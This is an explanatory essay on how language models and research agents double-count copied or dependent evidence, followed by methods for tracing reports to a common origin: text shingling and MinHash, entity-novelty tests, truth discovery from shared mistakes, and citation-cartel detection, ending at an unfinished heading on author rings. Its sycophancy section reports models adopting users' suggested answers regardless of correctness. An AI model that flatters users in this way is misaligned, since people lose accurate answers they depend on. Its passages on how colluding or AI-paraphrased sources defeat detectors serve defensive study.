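An agent often has to choose between one good source and several poor ones. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied this choice in 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model saw two tables about an invented person, building or event that disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much the attributions changed the probability the model gave each answer.

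The models had fairly consistent preferences. Eleven of the 13 favored government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. The researchers then set one government source against social media users in three ways:

| What the model saw | Average shift from the original preference |
|---|---|
| The social media table twice, from two different users | 33.9 points |
| The social media table twice, from the same user | 30.0 points |
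| The social media table once, with both users named above it | 6.2 points |

The models shifted their preference in response to repeated text rather than the number of people reporting it. The shift was large whenever the table appeared twice. All 13 models came to prefer the social media version when one user repeated it, and all kept their preference for the government when two users shared a single table. If the number of users had driven the shift, the two arrangements with two users would have had similar effects, and the arrangement with one user would have had little effect.

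The 13 models included the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which ignored three copies from a single outlet in the experiment by Metales and colleagues. In one test, the model judged whether a claim was true and could reject it, while in the other it had to pick one of two conflicting tables. Any figure for how much a model over-counts copies may therefore depend heavily on the question.

Schuster and colleagues also told the models to assess credibility and not to let simple repetition influence them. This weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original preferences. Further training worked better: the researchers trained Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to give the same answers with and without a repeated table, and added a prompt to consider credibility. The effect of repetition on the choice between government and social media sources fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. The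 invented tables were tidy, and the researchers don't know whether the training would carry over to ordinary web pages.

Web pages are messier, but copied evidence seems to affect models' answers in ordinary prose too. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) used real arguments about debatable claims. Padding a prompt from three pieces of evidence to six with copies measurably changed the answers in all eight combinations of model and subject area.

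People make similar mistakes, though not necessarily for the same reason. Schuster and colleagues compare their result to the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more accurate after hearing it again, sometimes even when its source is poor. In 2019 the economists Enke and Zimmermann described "correlation neglect", the habit of treating related pieces of information as independent. The same year the psychologists Yousif, Aboody and Keil reported that people fail to distinguish a true consensus from one that rests on a single source. A person reading an agent's answer may therefore miss the agent's double counting.

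### Two papers from one trial

Copies are easy to identify from their text, but medical researchers often publish several different papers from one clinical trial. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested whether models count such papers as separate studies. One case concerned the claim that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. The model first received the main paper from the STRIVE trial. The two papers that could be added were a later analysis of STRIVE and a report of a separate trial, ARISE.

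In one task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 saw both extra papers and had to pick the independent one. It was right ten times out of ten, for erenumab and for two other medical claims. In a separate task, it saw the original evidence with only one paper added and filled in a structured assessment of all the evidence. When the added paper came from the same trial, GPT-5.5 marked it as independent corroboration five times out of five, for all three claims.

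In 45 control runs, the researchers added either an exact repeat or nothing, and GPT-5.5 correctly reported a duplicate or no change every time. It could discount a document it had already seen, but not a new document about the same patients.

This is a labeling mistake, and a model could make it without becoming much more confident in the claim. A second paper from the same trial can also add useful detail. The main result rests on only three medical claims. Repeating a prompt shows how stable an answer is but adds no new cases.

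The two tasks also took place in separate conversations, so GPT-5.5 may never have checked during the assessment whether the papers shared a trial. Results from more explicit prompts suggest that this was the problem. For one claim, Krishna and colleagues tried stating that the added paper came from the same trial and, separately, giving only a general policy on dependent studies. Either change stopped the error. In two other cases, an instruction to combine evidence by trial cut the errors from four in five to none, and the model still gave weight to the independent trial. GPT-5.5 apparently could detect a shared trial and infer what it implied, but needed a prompt to do so during the assessment.

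Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, also identified the independent trial every time, but it kept crediting the same-trial paper even when the prompt stated the relationship outright. Instructing it to combine evidence by trial didn't help. The same instruction failed with Gemma-3-4B and worked for Ministral-3-8B in the one case that could be scored. The small models' results are incomplete because many of their answers broke the required format and weren't scored.

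### Recognizing a cue and using it

A larger experiment found the same gap between recognizing which source has the better record and using that information. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios. In one test, two sources disagreed, and one had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, separately, which side it would take, then swapped the records.

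Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, but swapping the records changed its choices by 0 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 also identified the better source almost every time, but the swap changed their choices by only 33 and 6 points, respectively. GPT-6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, always identified the better source and changed its choice every time the records were swapped.

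The scenarios also tested dependence. Repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choice by 2 points, and adding a second speaker who passed on the same observation changed it by about 6. Giving the second speaker a separate observation moved the choice by a further 59 points. Repetition had almost no effect on this mid-sized model here, unlike on the small models in the other experiments. A separate observation from the second speaker moved GPT-5.4's choice by 75 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42.

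GPT-6 Sol's result did not hold up in another arrangement, which shows that one test of dependence is a poor guide to the next. When the researchers varied evidence quality, independence and the sources' records together, independence moved GPT-6 Sol by less than 1 point, compared with 55 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 70 for GPT-5.4. GPT-6 Sol may have based its choices on the sources' records, but the experiment doesn't establish that. Zhang and colleagues set no correct answer for these choices, so the numbers show what a model responds to but not whether it responds by the right amount.

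For three of the Qwen models, the researchers also restated the relevant facts just before the decision. In Qwen3.5-27B, this raised the effect of swapping the records from 1 point to about 26. Setting the facts out by source and adding a rule for weighing them raised it to 64. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B's decisions still did not depend on the records, but the rule made them depend more on whether reports shared an origin. A prompt that corrects a habit in one model may therefore have no effect on that habit in another.

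### What the newest models do

Many of these failures come from small models, or from models with little room to reason. Schuster and colleagues measured the probability of an immediate answer, and Metales and colleagues limited answers to a few dozen words and gave Gemini Pro its smallest reasoning allowance. GPT-5.5's failure is harder to explain this way, because the model ran at a medium reasoning setting.

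Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested newer models on puzzles in which two sources each make three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact. Each report has a 65% chance of being right. The prompt states which source each report came from and how strongly errors are correlated within each source, so the correct probability can be calculated. Some versions of the prompt also included advice on how to handle this correlation, but the results below come from the version without it.

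If reports from the same source have a correlation of 0.3, three that agree are worth 1.70 independent reports. (The formula for the effective number of reports, which assumes normally distributed errors, gives a similar 1.88.) Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both gave the three reports a weight of 1.70. At a correlation of 0.6, the correct weight is 1.27, and both models gave that weight too.

Two cheaper models from the same companies did much worse, in opposite directions. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the three reports weights of 2.64 and 2.18 at those two correlations. When one source's reports were complete repeats of each other, and so worth exactly one report, Haiku gave them a weight of 2.91. That would raise a 50% probability to about 86%, when the right answer is 65%. GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the starting probability, giving the three reports a weight of less than one.

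The accurate models ran with reasoning set to low, while Haiku and Luna ran with it off. Shao and colleagues compared the models as people would deploy them, so their results can't separate the benefit of a better model from that of reasoning. Either way, the strongest recent models can clearly work out what dependence implies and apply it when a prompt presents it as a probability problem. The medical task given to GPT-5.5 was closer to an agent's usual work, because it used ordinary passages and didn't state a correlation.

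Telling a model where reports came from can also make it give too little weight to separate reports. In *Copies or Sources?* (2026), Gao, Li and colleagues gave models copied reports, summaries written by another model, and reports from separate sources, and compared the answers with exact probabilities for independent sources. As Shao and colleagues describe the results, statements about the sources could weaken the effect of documents that were not copies by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds. If a separate document should have raised the probability to 70%, this would leave it between 67% and 69%. The difference is small for one document, but it would recur many times for an agent that reads a hundred.

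Using several agents does not remove the problem if they all read the same material. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents shared one feed of information, and their acceptance of rumors stayed above 50% under a majority vote, and even when a judge model with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

A model that resists repeated claims may just be hard to persuade of anything. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, measured how often models changed an answer after someone suggested another one. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. Opus 5's lower rate is not clearly safer, because half of the suggestions were correct. When correct suggestions came from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy,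 Opus 5 adopted only 27% of them, against 98% for Sonnet 5. A test with only false suggestions would not have shown that Opus 5 also resists correct ones.

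## Tracing reports to a common origin

The strongest recent models can discount repeated reports correctly when a prompt tells them how the reports are related. Web pages rarely come with that information, so a research agent has to work it out. Bara's proof means that no method can always do this from the reports alone, but many copies leave traces, such as a credit line, a run of identical words or the same odd mistake. An agent can look for them in this order:

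1. Split each page into separate claims.
2. For each claim, follow credits and citations back to whoever first observed or asserted it.
3. Compare the wording of the pages, to find copies that give no credit.
4. Compare names, dates and figures, to find copies in new words.
5. Compare the mistakes that sites make across many claims.
6. Record which pages share an origin, which have separate origins, and which remain uncertain.

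### Following a claim back

The splitting comes first because one page can have several origins. For example, the China Daily article about the Apollo-9 wristband took its account of the test from CCTV but got its replies from ByteDance and Alibaba.

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that an agent's log typically lists its queries and the papers it retrieved, but not which passage supports which claim. They propose storing a graph that links each claim to its evidence and keeps any conflicts visible.

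*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a prompt for judging search agents. It defines a source's "evidence root" as the origin of its support, and the judge must count the distinct roots among the cited sources. A separate interview, measurement or dataset adds a root, but a paraphrase with no new fact-gathering doesn't.

Following a citation means opening the cited page and finding the claim there. Rasheed and colleagues warn that retrieval by topic returns papers that mention both a treatment and a symptom, whether they show that the treatment works or that it doesn't, so a citation can look relevant without supporting the claim. The agent should keep following citations until it reaches someone's own observation, an unsupported assertion or a dead end.

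Sites sometimes reveal where they get their data in other ways. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) compared 55 stock-price websites and 38 flight-time websites. Eleven of the stock sites had the same layout and took their data from one company, Financial Content. Some flight sites displayed a partner's logo, and others embedded another site's search form or redirected queries to it.

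### Papers from one clinical trial

Many clinical trials have a number in a public registry, and papers about a trial usually quote it, which gives medical reviewers better evidence of a common origin than a credit line. Krishna and colleagues used these numbers, along with publication records and study descriptions, to establish which papers in their test came from the same trial. Both papers from the migraine trial STRIVE trace to registry number NCT02456740, while the separate ARISE trial has the number NCT02483585.

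A trial's registry number is most useful when the papers look unrelated. A later paper on QUEST, a trial of the asthma drug dupilumab, had a new title and publication identifier and addressed a new question, how results varied with patients' history of attacks. Its registry number, NCT02414854, still tied it to the original trial. Another dupilumab paper on a similar subject had a different number and reported a separate study.

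Krishna and colleagues report that the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, tells reviewers to link all reports of a study while keeping the useful information in each. A tool called Aggregator partly automates this by using metadata from PubMed, a database of medical papers, to cluster articles that probably report the same registered trial. Even after identifying papers as coming from one trial, an agent such as GPT-5.5 could still count them as independent.

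To keep the useful information, an agent needs to record which reports belong together, not only how many groups there are. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* gives the example of four pieces of evidence that form two pairs. There are two groups whether the first piece is paired with the second or the third, but each pairing puts different facts together.

### Comparing wording

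Most web pages have no registry number, and many copies don't credit their source. A program can find these copies by comparing text. The usual method starts by cutting each page into *shingles*, which are overlapping runs of words. With five-word shingles, "the battery lasts nine days in normal daily use" gives five, starting with "the battery lasts nine days" and "battery lasts nine days in". If another page says "normal office use" instead, three of its five shingles are the same and two are new.

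The *Jaccard similarity* of two pages is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of distinct shingles in both pages combined. Here it is 3/7, or 0.43. Changing one word lowers the similarity a lot in such a short sentence, but in a long article it affects at most five shingles out of hundreds.

Computing this for every pair would take too long, because 200,000 articles make about 20 billion pairs. *MinHash*, which Andrei Broder described in 1997, replaces each page with a short list of numbers. A hash function turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The program runs all of a page's shingles through one hash function and keeps only the smallest number.

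Two pages get the same smallest number when they share the lowest-scoring shingle in their combined set. Every shingle in that set is equally likely to score lowest, so the chance of a match equals the Jaccard similarity. The program repeats this with, say, 64 different hash functions. If two pages match on 48 of the 64 numbers, their estimated similarity is 48/64, or 0.75. For pages with a true similarity of 0.6, the estimate is typically off by about 0.06.

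*Locality-sensitive hashing* then avoids most of the comparisons. A common version splits each page's 64 numbers into 16 groups of four and compares only pages that match on all four numbers in at least one group. Two pages with a similarity of 0.6 have an 89% chance of passing this filter, while two with a similarity of 0.2 have about a 2.5% chance.

Metales and colleagues applied these methods to 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. They linked articles from different outlets with an estimated similarity of at least 0.6, then grouped the linked articles into "chains". The detector linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and many near-copies were missing from it.

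Of the 150 linked pairs that were classified, 52 carried the same news-agency story, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, and 31 were syndicated columns, press releases or other republished text. The remaining 27 were false matches, all caused by standard text such as login pages and paywall notices. Deleting any line that appeared in at least 20 articles raised the share of correct links from 82% to 97%, but it also removed seven correct links.

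To find out what the detector missed, Metales and colleagues made their own altered copies of 200 articles. The detector caught 92% of the copies edited as a client newspaper might edit them, with the agency credit and first line removed and the last 30% cut. It caught none of the copies paraphrased by an AI model, whichever of three models they used. A shingle detector is therefore good at finding honest republication but nearly useless against rewording that costs a few cents.

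### Comparing names and figures

A rewritten report usually keeps the original's people, places and numbers, whereas a reporter who covers the same event independently tends to find another witness or a different number. Metales and colleagues turned this into an *entity-novelty test*. A program extracts the names, dates, amounts and quotations from two reports, and the later report's novelty is the share of its items that the earlier one lacks. A later report with three new items out of ten has a novelty of 0.3, which the test counts as a copy because it is below 0.4.

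The test caught 91% of the rewrites by phi4, 90% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 81% of those by Llama 3.2. Metales and colleagues also assembled 100 pairs of articles that two of them, without seeing the scores, had judged to be independent reports of one event. The test wrongly flagged one of these pairs. Its AUC was 0.98 to 0.99, so a randomly chosen rewrite had lower novelty than a randomly chosen independent report about 98% or 99% of the time.

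Those figures apply to models told to keep every name and number. When phi4 was told to add three or four invented details, the test caught 74%. The test did much worse on ordinary journalism, recognizing only 17% of 63 pairs in which both articles came from one source, such as a wire story or a press release, because journalists who rework a press release usually add names and figures. The added material may be new evidence, but the central claim still has a single origin.

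Comparing shingles worked better than comparing names on those 63 pairs (an AUC of 0.90 versus about 0.62) because some journalists had kept long passages of the original. An agent should therefore run both tests. Neither test accounts for meaning, so a report that the minister confirmed a plan could look like a copy of a report that the minister denied it.

### Showing a judge one report per chain

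Metales and colleagues then tested whether finding copies leads to better decisions. They imagined a small model that keeps learning from the news and a larger model that judges which claims the small one should learn. They gave the larger model either every report of a claim or only the earliest report from each chain.

In one experiment, researchers inserted true and false claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran both detectors on them. The false claims spread in four ways, and the table shows how many claims each detector accepted.

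| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies in reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Lies in AI rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Lies in rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Lies from two colluding sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True claims | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

Removing the copies lowered phi4's acceptance of true claims by only 2.4 points. Llama 3.2's acceptance fell by 10 points, a loss of nearly a third of the true claims it had been accepting, because it had relied on repetition to accept true claims as well as false ones.

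The first row is partly circular because the same text detector had earlier found the chains that the reprints came from. The rows for rewrites don't have this problem, but they cover only one model's rewrites of 20 articles. In an earlier simulation with four judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, showing one report per chain reduced acceptance of reprinted lies by 10 to 24 points and acceptance of truths by at most 4.2 points. Gemini Flash improved least because it already accepted claims on the basis of a single report.

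Metales and colleagues also tried dropping the judge and accepting any claim that appeared in two separate chains. On the real articles, this rule accepted 45% of the lies with invented details and 99% of the colluding lies. It rejected half of the true claims, because only one chain had reported them. An attacker can also beat this rule more easily by sending more copies. If a detector independently catches each copy 92% of the time, there is a 57% chance that it misses at least one of ten, and a missed copy looks like a second source.

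### Comparing mistakes

Two websites can share facts without sharing any sentences, as online shops do when they list the same specifications. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) describes a way to detect copying in such data. The paper belongs to *truth discovery*, a branch of database research on deciding which value is right when many sources disagree. There is usually one right answer and many wrong ones, so two careful sources will often reach the right answer independently but will rarely make the same mistake. Shared mistakes therefore suggest copying more strongly than shared right answers do.

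Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, and each question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If the sources are independent, both are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Both are wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, but their wrong answers match only a tenth of the time, so the probability that they agree on a wrong answer is 0.004.

Now suppose one source copies 80% of its answers from the other and finds the rest itself. They share a false answer when a copied answer is false, with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, or when they happen to make the same mistake separately, which adds 0.2 × 0.004 = 0.0008. The other cases work the same way:

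| What the two sources give | If independent | If one copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true answer | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| The same false answer | 0.004 | 0.1608 | 40.2 |
| Different answers | 0.356 | 0.0712 | 0.2 |

Two sources are about 40 times more likely to share a false answer if one copied the other than if they worked independently, but only 1.2 times more likely to share a true one. About twenty shared true answers therefore provide as much evidence of copying as one shared mistake. Each disagreement is evidence against copying, since it is five times more likely if the sources worked independently.

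Suppose the initial probability that one source copies the other is 20%. If they share eight true answers and one false one and disagree on three, that probability rises only to 26%. If one of those disagreements had been another shared mistake, it would be 99%.

These ratios depend heavily on how many wrong answers are possible. With only one, as for a yes-or-no question, the ratio for a shared mistake falls from 40.2 to 4.2. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) gives an example about US state capitals with 50 possible wrong answers. There, one shared mistake makes copying about 49 times more likely, even though the sources are much less accurate. Two pages that give the same wrong serial number are therefore stronger evidence of copying than two that both wrongly say a product is waterproof.

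Dong and colleagues use repetition to get around the method's apparent need for the true answers, which the agent is still trying to find. The program starts with an estimate of who copies whom, counts votes for each answer with copied votes discounted, and uses the winning answers to improve the estimate. It repeats these steps until the answers stop changing.

In one small example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Only one source is right about all five. Two others copy a third, with a few errors, so a simple majority vote gets three researchers wrong. A program that estimates the probability of copying between sources initially rates it high for nearly all of them, giving 87% even for the two sources that share only true answers. By the second round that figure has fallen to 18%, while the probability within the real copying group stays above 97%. The program now has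 four researchers right, and it gets the fifth when it also gives more weight to sources that have been accurate so far.

The first vote already has to account for copying. Otherwise a heavily copied source wins that vote, its mistakes are counted as true, and its copiers appear to share only true claims.

A source that copies others still gets part of a vote, because it may have reached this answer independently. Suppose three sources agree, each pair has a 40% chance of being linked by copying, and a copier copies 80% of the time. The first source gets a full vote. The second gets 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68 of a vote. The third could have copied either of them, so it gets 0.68 × 0.68, or about 0.46. The total is about 2.14 votes.

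### Which source copied

Shared mistakes show that two sources are linked, but not which one copied the other. If both are equally accurate, as in the example above, the data fit either direction of copying equally well. If their accuracy differs, the accuracy of the items they share should resemble that of the original source.

Suppose site A is right 90% of the time and site B 60%. If A copied B, a copied answer would be false 40% of the time, but if B copied A, it would be false only 10% of the time. Each shared mistake is therefore about four times as likely if A copied B, while each shared true answer is 1.4 times as likely if B copied A. According to *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009), a source has also probably copied the items it shares if it is much more or less accurate on them than on its other items.

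*Global Detection of Complex Copying Relationships Between Sources* (Dong, Berti-Equille and colleagues, 2010) adds formatting as evidence of copying. In one example, a bookseller lists one author as "Loshin, Peter" and another as "Jonathan Lazar". Two other sellers each use one of these styles for the same books, so the inconsistent seller probably copied from both. The first author's name is actually Pete Loshin, so the shared "Peter" is further evidence of copying.

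Their method also uses the arrangement of the shared values. In a worked example, two sources agree on 12 of 20 details about five items. If the matches are scattered, copying is only 1.37 times more likely than independence. If the matches cover every detail of three items and none of the other two, copying is 188 times more likely, because people who copy an entry tend to copy all of it.

The 2010 method then tries to distinguish direct copying from copying through a third party. If two sites both copied a third, they will share its mistakes without having copied each other. The program picks out the links that best explain the others, then drops any link they already account for. In a test on 18 weather websites, comparing sites two at a time gave 38 links, of which 26 were wrong, and this step removed 23 of the wrong ones. Of the links that remained, 79% were real, and the method found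 79% of the known real links. It had trouble determining which site had copied which because each site formatted its data consistently.

An agent that only needs to count origins can often ignore which site copied which. If one site copied another, or both copied a third, the claim still has one origin. The direction of copying matters more when the agent has to choose which page to read closely.

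### How well shared mistakes work

Dong and colleagues tested the 2009 method on author lists for computer-science books from 877 online bookstores. For 100 books whose covers they could check, a simple vote gave the right authors 71% of the time. This rose to 83% when they discounted copied votes, and to 89% when they also accounted for each store's accuracy and for similar spellings. The stores that others copied most were not especially reliable. A vote among ten of them was right only 58% of the time.

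The later test on stocks and flights had mixed results. For flights, a simple vote was right 86.4% of the time and the copy-detecting method 94.3%. Several groups of flight sites were copying poor data, including one group of four that was right only 53% of the time. Some methods that weighted sources by accuracy but ignored copying did worse than a simple vote because they counted agreement within these groups as evidence of accuracy.

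Misidentifying which sources copy each other can produce less accurate results than ignoring copying altogether. On stock data, the copy-detecting method scored 89.2%, below the simple vote's 90.8%. Li and colleagues traced this to how the method treated numbers that were nearly right. It counted any value that differed from the truth as false, so two sites with the same slightly different figure appeared to share a mistake, and the method flagged copying almost everywhere. When the researchers supplied the known copying groups and each site's measured accuracy, the same method scored 95.8%, the highest of all those tested.

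*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes methods that detect dependence between sources from how they update their data over time, and others that use Twitter follows and retweets as outside evidence. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) found that the 2009 method's scores varied slightly from run to run because tied sources could appear in a different order. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) accounts for dependence when the sources are AI agents.

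A research agent's main difficulty is getting enough data. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 385,000 pairs of bookstores had ten or more books in common. Two news articles about one event may share only a few checkable details, so comparing mistakes works best on catalogs, databases and sites with many pages on the same subjects.

### What these methods miss

The common origin of two reports can be hidden. Two reporters may speak to the same press officer, agree not to name the person, and write articles with different background. Several of the weather sites took their data from two suppliers that the researchers couldn't collect from. Because the method could list only sources the researchers had collected from, it could at best link the suppliers' customers to one another.

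Stated origins can also be false. A forger can credit ten pages to ten invented laboratories, so that an agent following the credits would count ten origins. A forger could also label a rival's independent report as a reprint. The agent should treat a credit as another claim and check that the named source exists and contains the material. Anyone can paste a real registry number into a false paper, so the agent should also check that the registry's record matches the paper's drug, patients and design.

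Colluding sources are the hardest case, because they agree on a lie without copying each other's text. In the news test, removing copies barely changed how often the judges accepted such lies. Comparing sources' mistakes can expose colluders who share many false answers, but not those who collude on only one lie.

Dong and colleagues measured how many colluding liars it would take to defeat their method when the other 25 sources were not colluding. If the liars copied all of their leader's answers, a thousand of them could not change one result. If they copied only half of the answers and filled in the rest at random, they looked independent, and six liars could change a result. Four were enough if the leader was right about everything except the target and the others copied 80% of the leader's answers. Changing five results this way took more than 700 liars. A group can therefore plant one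 false claim more easily if it is accurate about everything else.

When an agent finds no link between two reports, it should record "no link found" rather than "independent", which is a stronger claim. Suppose an agent finds twelve pages on a wristband's battery life. Nine are near-copies of one press release, one reports the writer's own test, and two give no source. The agent has found two origins, and the two unsourced pages could add up to two more.

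## Detecting groups that cite one another too often

Comparing words and mistakes can show that one source copied another, but it can't expose groups of people who write separate papers and agree to cite one another. Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and citations, has methods for finding such groups, because citation counts influence hiring and funding and some editors and researchers inflate them. How well these methods work on journals suggests how far a research agent can trust a map of who cites whom.

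### Why journals lose their impact factors

A journal's impact factor for a year is the number of citations that year to items it published in the previous two years, divided by the number of articles and reviews among those items. Clarivate, the company that calculates impact factors, withholds them for a year from journals with abnormal citation patterns. Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) describes two such patterns. In self-citation, an unusually high share of the citations to a journal come from the journal itself. In citation stacking, a "donor" journal cites a "recipient" journal unusually often, and those citations concentrate on items from the two years that count toward the recipient's impact factor.

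Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) lists 16 journals suppressed for self-citation and four for stacking. One of the 16, *Media Education*, supplied 92% of the citations in its own impact factor. In one of the two stacking pairs, *Genetic Resources and Crop Evolution* supplied 31% of the citations in the impact factor of the *Asian Journal of Agriculture and Biology*, and 83% of its citations to that journal fell within the two-year window. A Clarivate spokesperson told Retraction Watch (2024), a news site that covers research misconduct, "We do not presume a motive".

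Sometimes the intent is easier to guess. In The Scholarly Kitchen (2012), a blog about academic publishing, the consultant Phil Davis described how the journal *Cell Transplantation* gained hundreds of citations from two articles. The first, a 2010 review in *Medical Science Monitor*, had 490 references, of which 445 were to *Cell Transplantation* papers from 2008 and 2009. Of the other 45, 44 were to *Medical Science Monitor* papers from the same two years. Three of the review's four authors sat on *Cell Transplantation*'s editorial board. Two of the three also published the second article, a review in *The Scientific World Journal* with 124 references, 96 of them to *Cell Transplantation*.

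Without these 541 citations, *Cell Transplantation*'s impact factor would have been 4.082 instead of 6.204. Publishing the first review cost $1,100. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Visualizing Citation Cartels* (2016) reports that Thomson Reuters, which calculated impact factors at the time, later suspended three of the four journals Davis had identified.

Davis found the articles partly through a tip from a scientist. The published data gave only the total citations from one journal to another, so he had to search for the articles responsible.

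### Telling a ring from a field

A program can search for groups whose members cite one another often and outsiders rarely. *Toward the Discovery of Citation Cartels in Citation Networks* (Fister, Fister and Perc, 2016) defines a citation cartel in roughly this way, by analogy with communities in network science. But every research field is also a community in this sense. Iztok Fister Jr., the paper's first author, told Retraction Watch that the line between a field and a cartel is often very thin, and that the program can only identify possible cartels, which experts must then check by reading the papers. He would look for signs such as an unusually small number of journals and authors, and journals that share editors.

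*Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks* (Kojaku, Livan and Masuda, 2021) describes CIDRE ("citation donors and recipients"), a program for finding journals that cite one another more than a *null model* predicts. The null model estimates statistically how much journals would cite one another without manipulation, given their size and field.

The program starts with a network of 48,821 journals. For each year and each pair of journals, it records how many times the first cited papers that the second had published in the previous two years. It then sorts the journals into blocks with similar citation habits, which roughly match research fields, and calculates how many citations to expect from journal A to journal B:

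expected citations = (citations from A's block to B's block) × (A's share of the citations its block gives) × (B's share of the citations its block receives)

Suppose A and B belong to a field whose journals cite one another 80,000 times a year. A, a large journal, gives 2,000 citations, 2% of the field's total. B, a small one, receives 500, or 0.5%. The expected number of citations from A to B is 80,000 × 0.02 × 0.005 = 8.

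CIDRE then calculates how often chance alone would produce a count at least as high as the real one. If A cited B 12 times, that would be unremarkable, because chance would produce 12 or more citations about 11% of the time. A count of 100 would practically never happen by chance. If the model ignored fields and spread A's citations over a network with 10 million citations, the expected count from A to B would be only 0.1, and an ordinary 12 would look like manipulation.

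CIDRE marks the citations from A to B as excessive if they pass two tests. The count must be too high for chance, after a correction for the huge number of pairs tested, and more than half of A's citations to B must be to papers from the previous two years. Each journal then gets two scores within a group:

- Its *recipient score* is the share of all the citations it receives that are excessive and come from other members of the group.
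- Its *donor score* is the share of all the citations it gives that are excessive and go to other members.

If A cites B 100 times, B's recipient score is 100/500, or 0.20, and A's donor score is 100/2,000, or 0.05.

CIDRE starts by treating all the journals as one group. It removes every journal whose scores are both below 0.15, recalculates the scores of the others, and repeats this until there are no more journals to remove. The remaining journals form separate clusters linked by excessive citations, and CIDRE reports each cluster with more than 50 citations between its members. Kojaku and colleagues chose 0.15 because every recipient suspended for stacking had received at least 15% of its citations from its donors.

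### What CIDRE finds and misses

CIDRE found 184 groups in the data for 2010 to 2019, with an average of four journals each. Kojaku and colleagues compared them with 22 groups of journals that had lost their impact factors for stacking. CIDRE found 12 of the 22, ten of them before their suspension. Three standard programs for finding communities found none of them, even when the researchers set two of the programs to detect very small groups. Density alone is therefore a poor sign of a ring, and the null model substantially improved detection.

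Of the 184 groups, 159 had never been suspended. In 93 of these, a single paper or author supplied more than a fifth of the citations within the group. Some had innocent explanations. *Keats-Shelley Journal* publishes an annual bibliography, and one 42-page edition, with 40 pages of references, was enough to put eight literature journals in a group.

Two other groups looked almost the same in the data, but the second was much more worrying. Papers in two crystallography journals cited one paper 594 times because the journals required authors to cite it if they had used the software it described. Papers in two surgery journals cited one paper 483 times because the journals required authors to cite its guidelines for writing case reports. The guidelines' author was an editor of the journal that published them and of one of the two journals that required the citation.

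CIDRE flagged the surgery journals in data from 2018 and 2019. In March 2026, a Retraction Watch investigation found that compulsory citation of guidelines had inflated the *International Journal of Surgery*'s impact factor. A week later, Clarivate stopped indexing new content from it and five sister journals while it re-evaluated them, saying it had concerns about the quality of their content. In April, Retraction Watch (2026) reported that the publisher had dropped some of the citation requirements. CIDRE's flag was a useful warning years in advance, but someone still had to find out why the citations were there.

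CIDRE has done much worse on recent cases. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?*, ran it on open citation data, and it detected none of 15 donor-recipient pairs that Clarivate had named for 2018 to 2023. Data were missing for some pairs, but CIDRE also missed two pairs that had good data.

The example of journals A and B shows why. B gets a fifth of its citations from A, but A is so large that its 100 citations to B are only 5% of those it gives. CIDRE removes A for having low scores. B has no donor left in the group, so its score falls to zero and CIDRE removes it too. This happened with the journal *Optik*, whose donor score was only 0.057, although the journal it cited excessively had a recipient score of 0.83. Lowering the donor threshold didn't help, because it kept so many large journals that the groups merged, until the largest had 3,056 members.

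Mohasel Arjomandi tried CIDRE's test for excessive citations without its search for groups. This version flags any journal that receives at least 50 excessive citations, if they make up at least 15% of its total. It flagged 10 of 28 journals that Clarivate had listed for stacking, compared with 3.4% of all journals. Part of that gap is due to size, because small journals can't reach 50 excessive citations. Among journals of similar size, listed ones were still five times as likely to be flagged as unlisted ones. This version flagged *Granular Computing* every year from 2016 to 2020, and Clarivate listed the journal for 2023.

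A much simpler rule did nearly as well. It flagged any journal that got at least 50 citations, and at least 15% of its total, from one other journal. It caught 7 of the 28, compared with the program's 10, a difference that could easily be chance. There was clearer evidence that modeling fields helped. When Mohasel Arjomandi put all the journals in a single block instead, the program flagged 3.4 times as many journals but caught only four more of the 28.

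### Rings of authors

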